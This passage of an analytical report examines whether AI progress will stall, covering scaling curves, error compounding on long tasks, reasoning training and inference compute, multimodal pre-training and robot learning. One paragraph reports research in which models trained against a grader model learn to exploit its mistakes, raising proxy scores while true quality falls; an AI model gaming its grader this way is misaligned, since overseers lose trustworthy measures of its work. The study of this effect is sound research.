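The evidence for this curve is thin. Shukla anchored it to just two models, and Anthropic does not publish the training compute for the one it made. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the DeepMind formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is less than half as large. Most importantly, he chose an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%, and scores on any test with a maximum must flatten however quickly the models improve.

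Suppose every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by e, or about 2.7. A model that starts at 50% accuracy then goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3, even though the ratio grows by the same factor each time. Shukla estimates that going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute, but that improvement also halves the number of wrong answers, which matters most on long tasks.

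### Small gains on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how much longer a task a model can complete as it makes fewer mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and solve for H:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

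For a success rate of one half, this gives:

p = 90%: about 7 steps
p = 99%: about 69 steps
p = 99.9%: about 693 steps

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks that the model can complete half the time ten times as long. The same reasoning underlies LeCun's argument that small errors ruin long answers.

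Returns to compute still diminish. If mistakes per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the length of tasks that models can complete would take 49 to 90 times the effective compute. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, the reducible loss would fall by 34% a year, and the tasks would become about 1.5 times as long each year. METR's measurements, as cited by Sinha and colleagues, showed the length doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. On this simple assumption, lower pre-training loss alone would not explain the trend, and some of the growth probably came from other sources, such as reasoning training.

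Like LeCun's argument, the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. It also assumes that a mistake is equally likely at every step, which Sinha and colleagues tested. They gave models a list in which each five-letter word stood for a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer, so a test of single steps would have missed most of their advantage. But even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

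Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem. For models without reasoning training, the simple formula overstates how long a task they can manage.

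Self-correction lets a model complete longer tasks. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps without an uncorrected mistake, instead of 69.

The steps in real tasks also vary widely in difficulty. If 60% of the projects in some field include a step that a model can't do at all, its success rate in that field can't exceed 40%, however reliable it is on everything else. Further improvement on the easy steps would then help little, and progress would depend on whether scaling or a new method made the hard step possible.

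### Conditions under which returns fall

Returns to further scaling fall, or fall faster, when:

- inputs grow by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor
- a developer enlarges the model without adding data, or adds data without enlarging the model
- fresh text runs short and the developer repeats the old text more than about five to ten times
- better algorithms arrive more slowly, perhaps because compute is also growing more slowly
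- most of the remaining loss comes from text that nobody could predict
- users need single answers to questions that models already answer well
- long tasks contain a step the model can't do, or the model builds on its own mistakes without correcting them

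## Whether reasoning training and longer thinking renew the gains

Since late 2024, developers have relied on two uses of compute besides pre-training. Reasoning training improves a model after pre-training, and inference compute lets the finished model work longer on each answer. Developers used little compute for either at first, so they could multiply the amount many times before cost became a serious obstacle.

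### Learning from checkable answers

In reasoning training, the model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch. A program rewards correct answers or code that passes its tests, and an algorithm such as GRPO adjusts the model before the next batch. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require people to write out solutions for the model to imitate, so the model can find methods that no person has shown it. But each reward carries very little information. In pre-training, the model can learn from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt of 10,000 tokens ends in a single right-or-wrong verdict that doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training does.

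### Longer reasoning, more attempts and a checker

Besides reasoning for longer, a model can use more inference compute by making many separate attempts and giving the most common answer. Alternatively, a checker (a program, a person or another model) can pick one of the attempts.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

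1 attempt: 10%
10 attempts: 65%
44 attempts: 99%

Extra attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the right answer. Choosing the most common answer fails if a wrong answer turns up in 20% of attempts and every other answer turns up less often, because more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

An imperfect checker helps only up to a point. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts the checker accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right 69% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. On a harder problem that the model solves in only 1% of attempts, an accepted answer is right just 17% of the time, so harder problems need more reliable checkers.

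The calculation also assumes that the model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine has the same average, but giving it 44 attempts would not raise its score.

### Why progress picked up

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute used for either reinforcement learning or inference. By Ord's reading, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.

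The training also took little compute. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. This was 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

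Much of the improvement came from longer answers. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Training contributed to this by teaching the model to use long chains of reasoning productively, but customers pay for the extra tokens with every answer.

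### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how returns to reasoning training diminish. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They described its progress with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average success rate on problems kept out of training, C is the compute spent on reasoning training, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's best method. At that value, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, after which further training of the same kind adds almost nothing.

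A curve fitted to the first half of the longest training run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, closely predicted the second half. This is good evidence that a single run levels off predictably, but other runs can have higher ceilings. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method, though it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Longer answers slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

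A steady gain early in a training run is weak evidence that the gain will continue. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 steps of two training runs and fitted both a curve that levels off at a ceiling and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers continued the runs to step 350, the one trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off on several tests.

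### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reasoning training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, the gains must end once the model does them reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training does only this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after such training, gave each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

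The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

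A model can get better on the first measure and worse on the second. Suppose it solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, so its average success rate rises from 17.5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Some right answers might have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. The original model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 of these problems it solved. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by luck, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

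Even if the original model sets the limit, current training is far from reaching it. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's success rate in one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the original model's success rate in 256 attempts. They also found that a small model can learn new methods by imitating a stronger one, but the best model has no stronger model to imitate.

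Later work found exceptions. In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported that it found solutions beyond the original model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that the result depends on the training problems, the test and the original model. On BoxNet, a puzzle that their original model rarely solved, mathematics training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On the 2024 AIME problems, the same training raised the success rate with one attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts.

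They also found that the model used fewer methods per question after training, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove the methods were new, because a method the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 attempts.

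Chess provides a cleaner test because researchers can control everything the model trains on. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on records of human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

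These results make the dispute less important for users than it first appears. Someone who can't check 1,000 answers doesn't benefit from a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes the model right half the time, that person has gained an ability, even if the model hasn't learned a new method.

The results matter for the chance of a plateau because they suggest that reasoning training depends on pre-training. In the chess experiments, models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more games generally improved faster. A smaller experiment with a language model on mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that no later training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pre-training. That is probably too strong, since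 a model might combine old skills into a new one. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also finds it hard to teach missing reasoning skills after pre-training, and recommends including reasoning examples early in pre-training.

### What ten times the reasoning training buys

Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the returns to training and inference. Multiplying o1's reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Across o1 and o3, 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Each tenfold increase in training therefore added roughly 16 percentage points, compared with 30 for inference. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

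Developers can sustain such increases only while reinforcement learning uses a small share of total compute. The table starts with a model whose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as its pre-training, and each later row multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total |
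|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |
| 100 | 101 | 818% |

Ord estimates that each new row adds roughly the same gain while the score is in the middle of its range. The first tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the total training budget, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from that point. He expected another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap increases ended.

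Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. This objection is fair, because Ord's training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition, and Khatri and colleagues showed that better methods can change both the slope and the ceiling. The gain in each row of the table could therefore be larger than Ord estimates. But the costs don't depend on his estimate, so further tenfold increases will be expensive even if they bring larger gains.

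### Cheaper answers and more expensive ones

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. If longer reasoning made an answer 30 times as expensive, price declines at that rate would offset the increase in about three years.

The price per token can be misleading, however. If a new model charges a tenth as much per token but needs five times as many tokens, an answer costs half as much, not a tenth. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the cost of running whole benchmarks. It found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Customers who always want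 the best results may therefore pay more each year, even as last year's results get cheaper.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task can also rise because models complete larger tasks, which is not a bad sign. Suppose a person earns $60 an hour, and a model spends $5 on a task that would take that person an hour. If a better model spends $40 on an eight-hour task, its cost is still one-twelfth of the person's wages. But if it needs $150 of extra reasoning to complete the one-hour task, hiring the person is cheaper. The essay argues that most of the recent progress probably did not come from this second, unsustainable kind of spending.

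A chip shortage could still raise the price of the best models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts a shortage soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with very long texts. Everyday users would move to smaller models, while those willing to pay more would keep access to the best ones. Since smaller models are also improving quickly, most people might notice a delay before they get new abilities rather than a plateau.

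### Answers that are hard to check

Reasoning training is much harder to apply when no program can judge the answer. Cheng and colleagues generated 16 attempts at each of 512 problems in every training step, or about 1.6 million attempts over 200 steps. If a person needed five minutes to grade each attempt, the grading would take about 137,000 hours, or 68 years of full-time work. For a business plan or a medical treatment, the outcome might also take months or years to appear.

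Developers can train a model on scores from a grader model that imitates human graders, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied this by using a large model in place of human graders and training smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised answers to score well with the smaller models, those scores kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

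Another approach is to divide a judgement into specific points. A grader might check whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction or tells the patient when to seek urgent care. This makes grading more consistent, but an answer can satisfy every point and still give bad advice about something not on the list.

Skills learned in mathematics might also carry over to other subjects, which would make the lack of checkers less important. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Developers therefore can't assume that better mathematical reasoning will bring better legal or business advice. This may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra often misjudged what its users wanted.

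### After the cheap increases

Reasoning training has brought a one-time gain and a continuing source of further gains. The one-time gain came from raising reasoning training's share of the training budget from almost nothing, and from teaching models to use long chains of reasoning for the first time. Developers can't repeat either step. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

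In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total training budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are far too small to determine the right share for a leading chatbot, but the results suggest that developers with larger training budgets should keep spending on both stages rather than replace pre-training with reinforcement learning.

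Ord's estimate of 16 points per tenfold increase gives a rough idea of the slower pace. If compute for reinforcement learning grew fivefold a year, a score in the middle of its range would rise by about 11 points a year, compared with about 2 points if compute grew only 1.4-fold. Better algorithms and stronger pre-trained models would add to these gains. Better checkers could also add to them by making reasoning training possible in new subjects, where developers might still find some of the easy early gains they have already used up in mathematics and programming.

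## Whether images, sound and video make models more capable

Stronger pre-training would also give reasoning training more to build on. Pictures, sound and video could strengthen pre-training because they contain information that people rarely write down. Researchers can test this by training two models that differ only in whether their data included pictures, for example, and then comparing them on text-only tasks.

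### From pixels to tokens

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, far too many for a language model to process one by one. One solution is to give the model a vocabulary of visual patterns. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, used a separate network to turn each picture into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 learned patterns. Each token takes 13 bits, so a 256-pixel picture shrinks to about 1.7 kilobytes, less than 1% of its original size. The language model can predict these tokens just as it predicts words, which lets it produce pictures as well as read them.

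Other models have no visual vocabulary and instead cut each picture into small squares, as described in the first section. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) used 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels for each picture in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*.

Aghajanyan and colleagues represented speech with 50 tokens per second, drawn from a set of 2,000 sounds. At that rate, a minute of speech takes 3,000 tokens, while a transcript takes about 200. Much of the difference is repetition, since a single vowel can last for several tokens. Models usually receive video as a series of still pictures. At one picture per second and 256 tokens each, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens.

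### Adding vision later or training on everything from the start

Many developers connect a finished language model to a separately trained vision network and then continue training with pictures. This design is called late fusion. In early fusion, a single network processes image squares and words together from its first layer. A model that trains on all its kinds of data from the beginning is called a native multimodal model.

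Shukor and colleagues trained 457 native multimodal models, some with early fusion and some with late fusion. The loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.0492 with early fusion and −0.0494 with late fusion. The exponent for GPT-3, which was trained only on text, was −0.048. In all three cases, ten times the compute cuts the total loss by 10–11%. Returns therefore diminished at about the same rate with images as with text alone.

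The team also compared native training with adding pictures to a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The native model caught up on picture captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but on plain text and illustrated web pages it could need up to a trillion. A developer that already has a good language model can avoid much of that training by adding vision later.

### When two kinds of data compete

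Because a model has a limited number of parameters, learning to process speech may leave less room for learning text. Aghajanyan and colleagues studied this in more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, computer code and molecules written as strings of symbols. They described a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data with the formula

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

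L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C is the most that the two kinds can help each other. The last two terms measure competition, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D grow.

Suppose the separate models have an average loss of 3.0 and C is 0.1. If competition adds 0.3 to the loss of a small mixed model, its loss is 3.0 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 3.2, so separate models are better. If competition adds only 0.04 in a large mixed model, its loss is 3.0 − 0.1 + 0.04 = 2.94, so the mixed model is better.

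The team predicted that a model with 28.35 billion parameters, trained on 45.12 billion tokens, would need the least compute to reach the point where speech and text stop competing. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate speech and text models. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the predicted point takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, so leading models are well past it.

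The team tested its prediction at that scale only for this pair of data types. The comparison also averages over speech and text, so all of the benefit could have been in speech, with no improvement in text.

The team also fitted the standard scaling formula to each kind of data separately. The table repeats the earlier calculation of how much ten times the compute helps, assuming the best split between model size and data.

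| Kind of data | α | β | Reducible loss that ten times the compute removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.37 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Speech | 0.31 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Images | 0.13 | 0.13 | 14% |

The result for text is lower than in the DeepMind fits, so the figures are best used for comparisons within this study. They suggest that scaling brings the smallest relative gains for images. One likely reason is that much of the detail in a picture, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, is hard to predict but unimportant.

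### Tests of transfer to text

In July 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, a large test of whether training on pictures improves a model's performance on text. They trained models that use between 71 million and 3 billion parameters for each token. Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and illustrated documents. The additional data hardly changed average scores on 16 text tests.

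The extra 75 billion tokens raised training compute by 30%. According to the team's fitted curves, a model trained on this mixture needs only 16.9% more compute than a text-only model to reach the same loss on text. The extra tokens helped with text about as much as using 11% more compute on text alone. But captions and illustrated documents also contain words, so the pictures may have contributed nothing.

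In October, three of the same researchers separated the effect of pictures from that of the words accompanying them. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a second version of each model on the same words in the same order, but with blank tokens in place of every picture. The two versions' losses on text differed by an average of only 0.006%, and their average scores on 15 language tests were about the same. The small benefit found in July probably came from the accompanying words.

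Spatial reasoning was an exception. The team used 15 text-only tests, with tasks such as tracking a position along a route. The largest model trained with pictures scored 44.25%, and an equivalent model trained without them scored 39.87%. The advantage lasted throughout training for locating objects, navigating and planning, but was much less consistent for geometry and physical common sense.

The planning test Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges a set of blocks. The model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of the problems, compared with 21.0% for its twin. It produced fewer legal plans that missed the goal, but about twice as many plans with an impossible move, such as picking up a block with another on top of it.

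Scaling improved scores on the spatial tests more than pictures did. The twins without pictures rose from 15.10% at the smallest size to 39.87% at the largest, a gain of almost 25 points. Pictures added about 4 more points at the largest size. Their benefit didn't grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters but only about 1.2 at 874 million. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

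The models in these experiments predicted only words, so they might have learned more by predicting pictures too. Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, with LeCun as a senior author, tested this in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026). They trained models to predict the next word in text and to reconstruct pictures and video frames from noisy versions. They compared some models trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of other data with a model trained only on the text.

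Adding raw video left the model's predictions of web text as good as before or slightly better, but made them slightly worse on a collection of notes that differed more from the training text. Adding captioned pictures worsened text predictions more, perhaps because captions are an unusual kind of writing. The benefit of text for image generation was clearer, as adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the pictures the model generated.

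Video also taught the models something about movement. Tong and colleagues trained them to predict what a camera would see after a given movement. A model trained on 50 billion tokens each of navigation data and video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. This supports LeCun's view that video can teach a model how the physical world behaves, though it isn't evidence that such knowledge makes models better at language in general.

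Pictures of documents may improve a model's language abilities more than pictures of the world do. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compares continuing a model's training on text extracted from scientific papers with continuing it on images of the same papers' pages. Training on the page images led to better scientific reasoning, even on tests without pictures. Extracting text can scramble formulas and tables and lose diagrams, so training on page images may get more out of the documents that developers already have.

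The models in the Tencent and Meta experiments were small compared with leading chatbots. Transfer could strengthen with scale, as it did for speech and text, but the gains in spatial reasoning are too uneven to establish such a trend.

### Video models that solve puzzles

A video generator can solve some puzzles without special training by generating a video of what happens next. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested this by giving Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, such as to move a dot through a maze without crossing the walls. Veo 3 then produced an eight-second video. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers tested it on more than 18,000 videos and that it could also simulate how objects float.

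On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 produced at least one correct solution in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes. Its predecessor, Veo 2, managed 14%. If every maze were equally hard, 78% in ten attempts would mean a success rate p per attempt given by

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78

so p is only about 14%. For Veo 2, p is about 1.5%. The improvement is large for models that Google released within about half a year of each other, but a user who can't recognise the correct video would still get a wrong answer most of the time. Veo 3 also failed at other tasks, including tying a knot and solving a jigsaw puzzle.

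It isn't always clear which part of Veo solves a problem. Veo uses a language model to rewrite the user's instructions before it generates the video, and the researchers acknowledge that for some tasks the solution probably comes from the language model. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from a picture, so the video generator probably contributed most to those solutions.

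Even so, reasoning by drawing takes a lot of computation. An eight-second video at 24 frames a second has 192 frames, and the model has to generate all the visible detail in each one, whereas a written answer to a small maze is a short list of turns. Video may be worth the extra computation for problems that are hard to put into words, such as how a cloth will fold.

### How much useful video there is

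Tong and colleagues describe the visual world as an "endless stream of signal", but developers can train only on recordings. YouTube provides a rough idea of the supply. People upload about 500 hours of video to it every minute, which comes to some 2.6 billion hours, or 9.5 trillion seconds, in ten years. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, that makes

9.5 trillion × 256 ≈ 2,400 trillion tokens

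This is about eight times Epoch AI's central estimate for public text. Using 24 frames per second would give nearly 60,000 trillion tokens but hardly any more information, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

Even one frame per second includes a lot of repetition. In a recorded lecture, the picture may barely change for minutes. If only one frame in 20 shows anything new, about 120 trillion tokens remain. If developers then keep the best tenth, as they might with text from the web, they have about 12 trillion, slightly less than the text Meta used for Llama-3. Both fractions are guesses, and better filters might keep more, but with these numbers the useful supply would be 200 times smaller than the raw count. Google, which owns YouTube, can also use these videos more easily than its competitors can.

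The speech in the videos may be more valuable for a chatbot than the pictures. If people talk for a third of the running time, transcripts at 200 tokens per minute would provide about 10 trillion tokens. That equals 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for text, or a third to a half of LeCun's much lower estimate. The transcripts could postpone a shortage of text somewhat, though a model could already learn most of what much everyday talk contains from existing text.

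Captioned pictures are scarcer than video. Shukor and colleagues used three collections containing about 3 billion captioned pictures in total, or roughly 770 billion tokens at 256 per picture. The scarcity matters because some skills require data in which two modalities appear together. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures of digits and recordings of spoken digits. One task was to add a digit in the picture to a digit in the recording and give the last digit of the sum, which is impossible to work out from either the picture or the recording alone.

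Extra pictures without recordings, or recordings without pictures, never helped with this task. Pairs didn't help at first either. The number of different pairs that the network needed before it began to improve was roughly

the larger of 2,900 and 40,000/k

where k is the number of times it trained on each pair. With ten passes it needed about 4,000 pairs, and with 20 or more passes about 2,900. These numbers apply only to this tiny network. But if larger models behave similarly, video with sound will be more useful than the same amount of silent video and separate audio.

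### College exams and clocks

Current models interpret pictures very well in some tests and badly in others. MMMU is a set of college-level questions with diagrams, charts, maps and other images. OpenAI reported a score of 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025, while the best group of human experts had scored 88.6%. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, leading models had reached or approached the human level. Yet on ClockBench, the clock-reading test from the first section, the best model was right only 50.1% of the time, far less often than people.

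High scores on MMMU don't always require good vision. A model that knows enough medicine may be able to guess the answer to a question about a scan from the wording and the choices. MMMU-Pro, a later and harder version, removes questions that models could answer without the picture and adds more wrong choices. Models scored 17 to 27 percentage points lower on it.

A clock leaves little to guess from, and its meaning depends on small differences in angle. Suppose a clock fills a picture 224 pixels wide and its minute hand is 100 pixels long. In one minute, the tip of the hand moves

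2π × 100 / 60 ≈ 10 pixels

which is less than the width of one of Shukor and colleagues' squares. The model therefore has to work out the position of the hand within a square, tell the two hands apart and combine their positions. Leading models can use more detailed pictures, which makes the first step easier but not the others.

Models' weakness at reading clocks is probably not permanent. When ClockBench appeared in September 2025, the best model scored about 13%, so the 50.1% in the AI Index was a large improvement. Both the clock result and the MMMU scores predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Developers could easily train for the test, since a program can draw millions of clocks and check the answers. But models needed such practice even after training on so many pictures, which is evidence that general visual training doesn't automatically teach every simple visual skill.

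### More data, new abilities or new customers

Multimodal training could delay a stall by providing more data, new abilities or new customers. The evidence is strongest for new abilities. Stanford HAI reports that agents' success rate on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of human performance. Many of these tasks require an agent to look at the screen and decide where to click, which a model that only reads text can't do. Better reasoning and programming probably explain some of the improvement, but they would be much less useful without vision.

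The case for multimodal data as a replacement for text is weak. Pictures and video improve a model's vision and some of its spatial reasoning, but experiments so far have found almost no effect on its general language ability. If good text runs out, a developer can't expect a trillion tokens of video to replace a trillion tokens of new text. Transcripts and images of documents are more promising, but both still rely on human language.

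None of these experiments can show whether multimodal products will bring in enough money to prevent an AI winter. Sales figures are also inconclusive, because companies usually sell vision as part of a general chatbot or programming assistant. Sales of generated video are easier to count separately, but video costs more to produce than text, so a large number of users alone would not make it profitable.

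## Whether robots can improve the way chatbots did

Robots might help AI avoid a stall in two ways. They could keep getting better at physical tasks such as housework even if chatbots stop improving. What they learn could also make AI models more capable in general, including at writing and reasoning. Companies often argue for both at once, but a robot that folds laundry well is evidence only for the first.

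### From camera image to movement

Robots used to run separate programs for seeing, planning and moving. A vision-language-action model replaces these with a single network. It takes in pictures from the robot's cameras, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and usually the current angles of the robot's joints. It processes the pictures and words as a multimodal chatbot does, but it outputs a command for the motors.

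Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, outputs these commands as if they were words. It divides each part of a movement into 256 levels. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, each level covers about 0.04 centimetres, and a move of 2 centimetres to the right is level 179. The model outputs one such number for each of three directions, three rotations and the opening of the gripper. It then processes a new picture and generates the next movement. A large network is too slow to repeat this for every small adjustment, so many newer models plan a short series of movements at once. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) generates up to 50 movements at a time.

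Developers train these models mainly by imitation. The model receives camera images from one moment of a demonstration and is trained to predict the demonstrator's next movement. Small errors can grow, because a gripper that drifts off the demonstrated path gives the model a view that its training data didn't include.

People can produce accurate training data by steering a robot by remote control, but this is slow. Simulations are cheap but get the physics of contact slightly wrong. Videos of people are plentiful but contain no motor commands. Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that this had more than doubled the speed of its π0.6 model on some of the hardest tasks.

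### More rooms instead of more repetitions

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how a robot's performance improves with more training data. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Their two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They trained models on data from 1 to 32 rooms, each with a different bottle or mouse, then tested them with new objects in new rooms.

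Testers scored each attempt on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as

1 − score = β × n^(−α)

where n is the number of rooms, each with its own object, and β and α are fitted constants. For the mouse task, the score was about 0.93 with 32 rooms, and the team predicted that 0.99 would take 1,191. Together these imply an α of roughly 0.5, so ten times as many rooms would remove about two-thirds of the remaining gap. But the curve rests on six data points and has no irreducible term. If the gripper simply can't pick up 3% of mice, no number of rooms will bring the score to 0.99.

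Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping, and the team recommends about 50 per room. Following this advice, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The robots then succeeded in about 90% of attempts in new rooms.

At that rate, collecting data for 1,000 tasks would take eight people about a year. But this would produce 1,000 separate models for short tasks, and real jobs combine many short tasks. With a 90% chance of success at each step, a robot completes a ten-step job only 35% of the time. Lin and colleagues did not study models that can take on new tasks. They thought such models would require data from thousands of tasks.

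The robots also depended heavily on progress elsewhere in AI. The water-pouring score was 0.90 with a vision network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures, but 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch. Enlarging the vision network also helped, while enlarging the part that generates movements did not.

### Half a million hours of handwork

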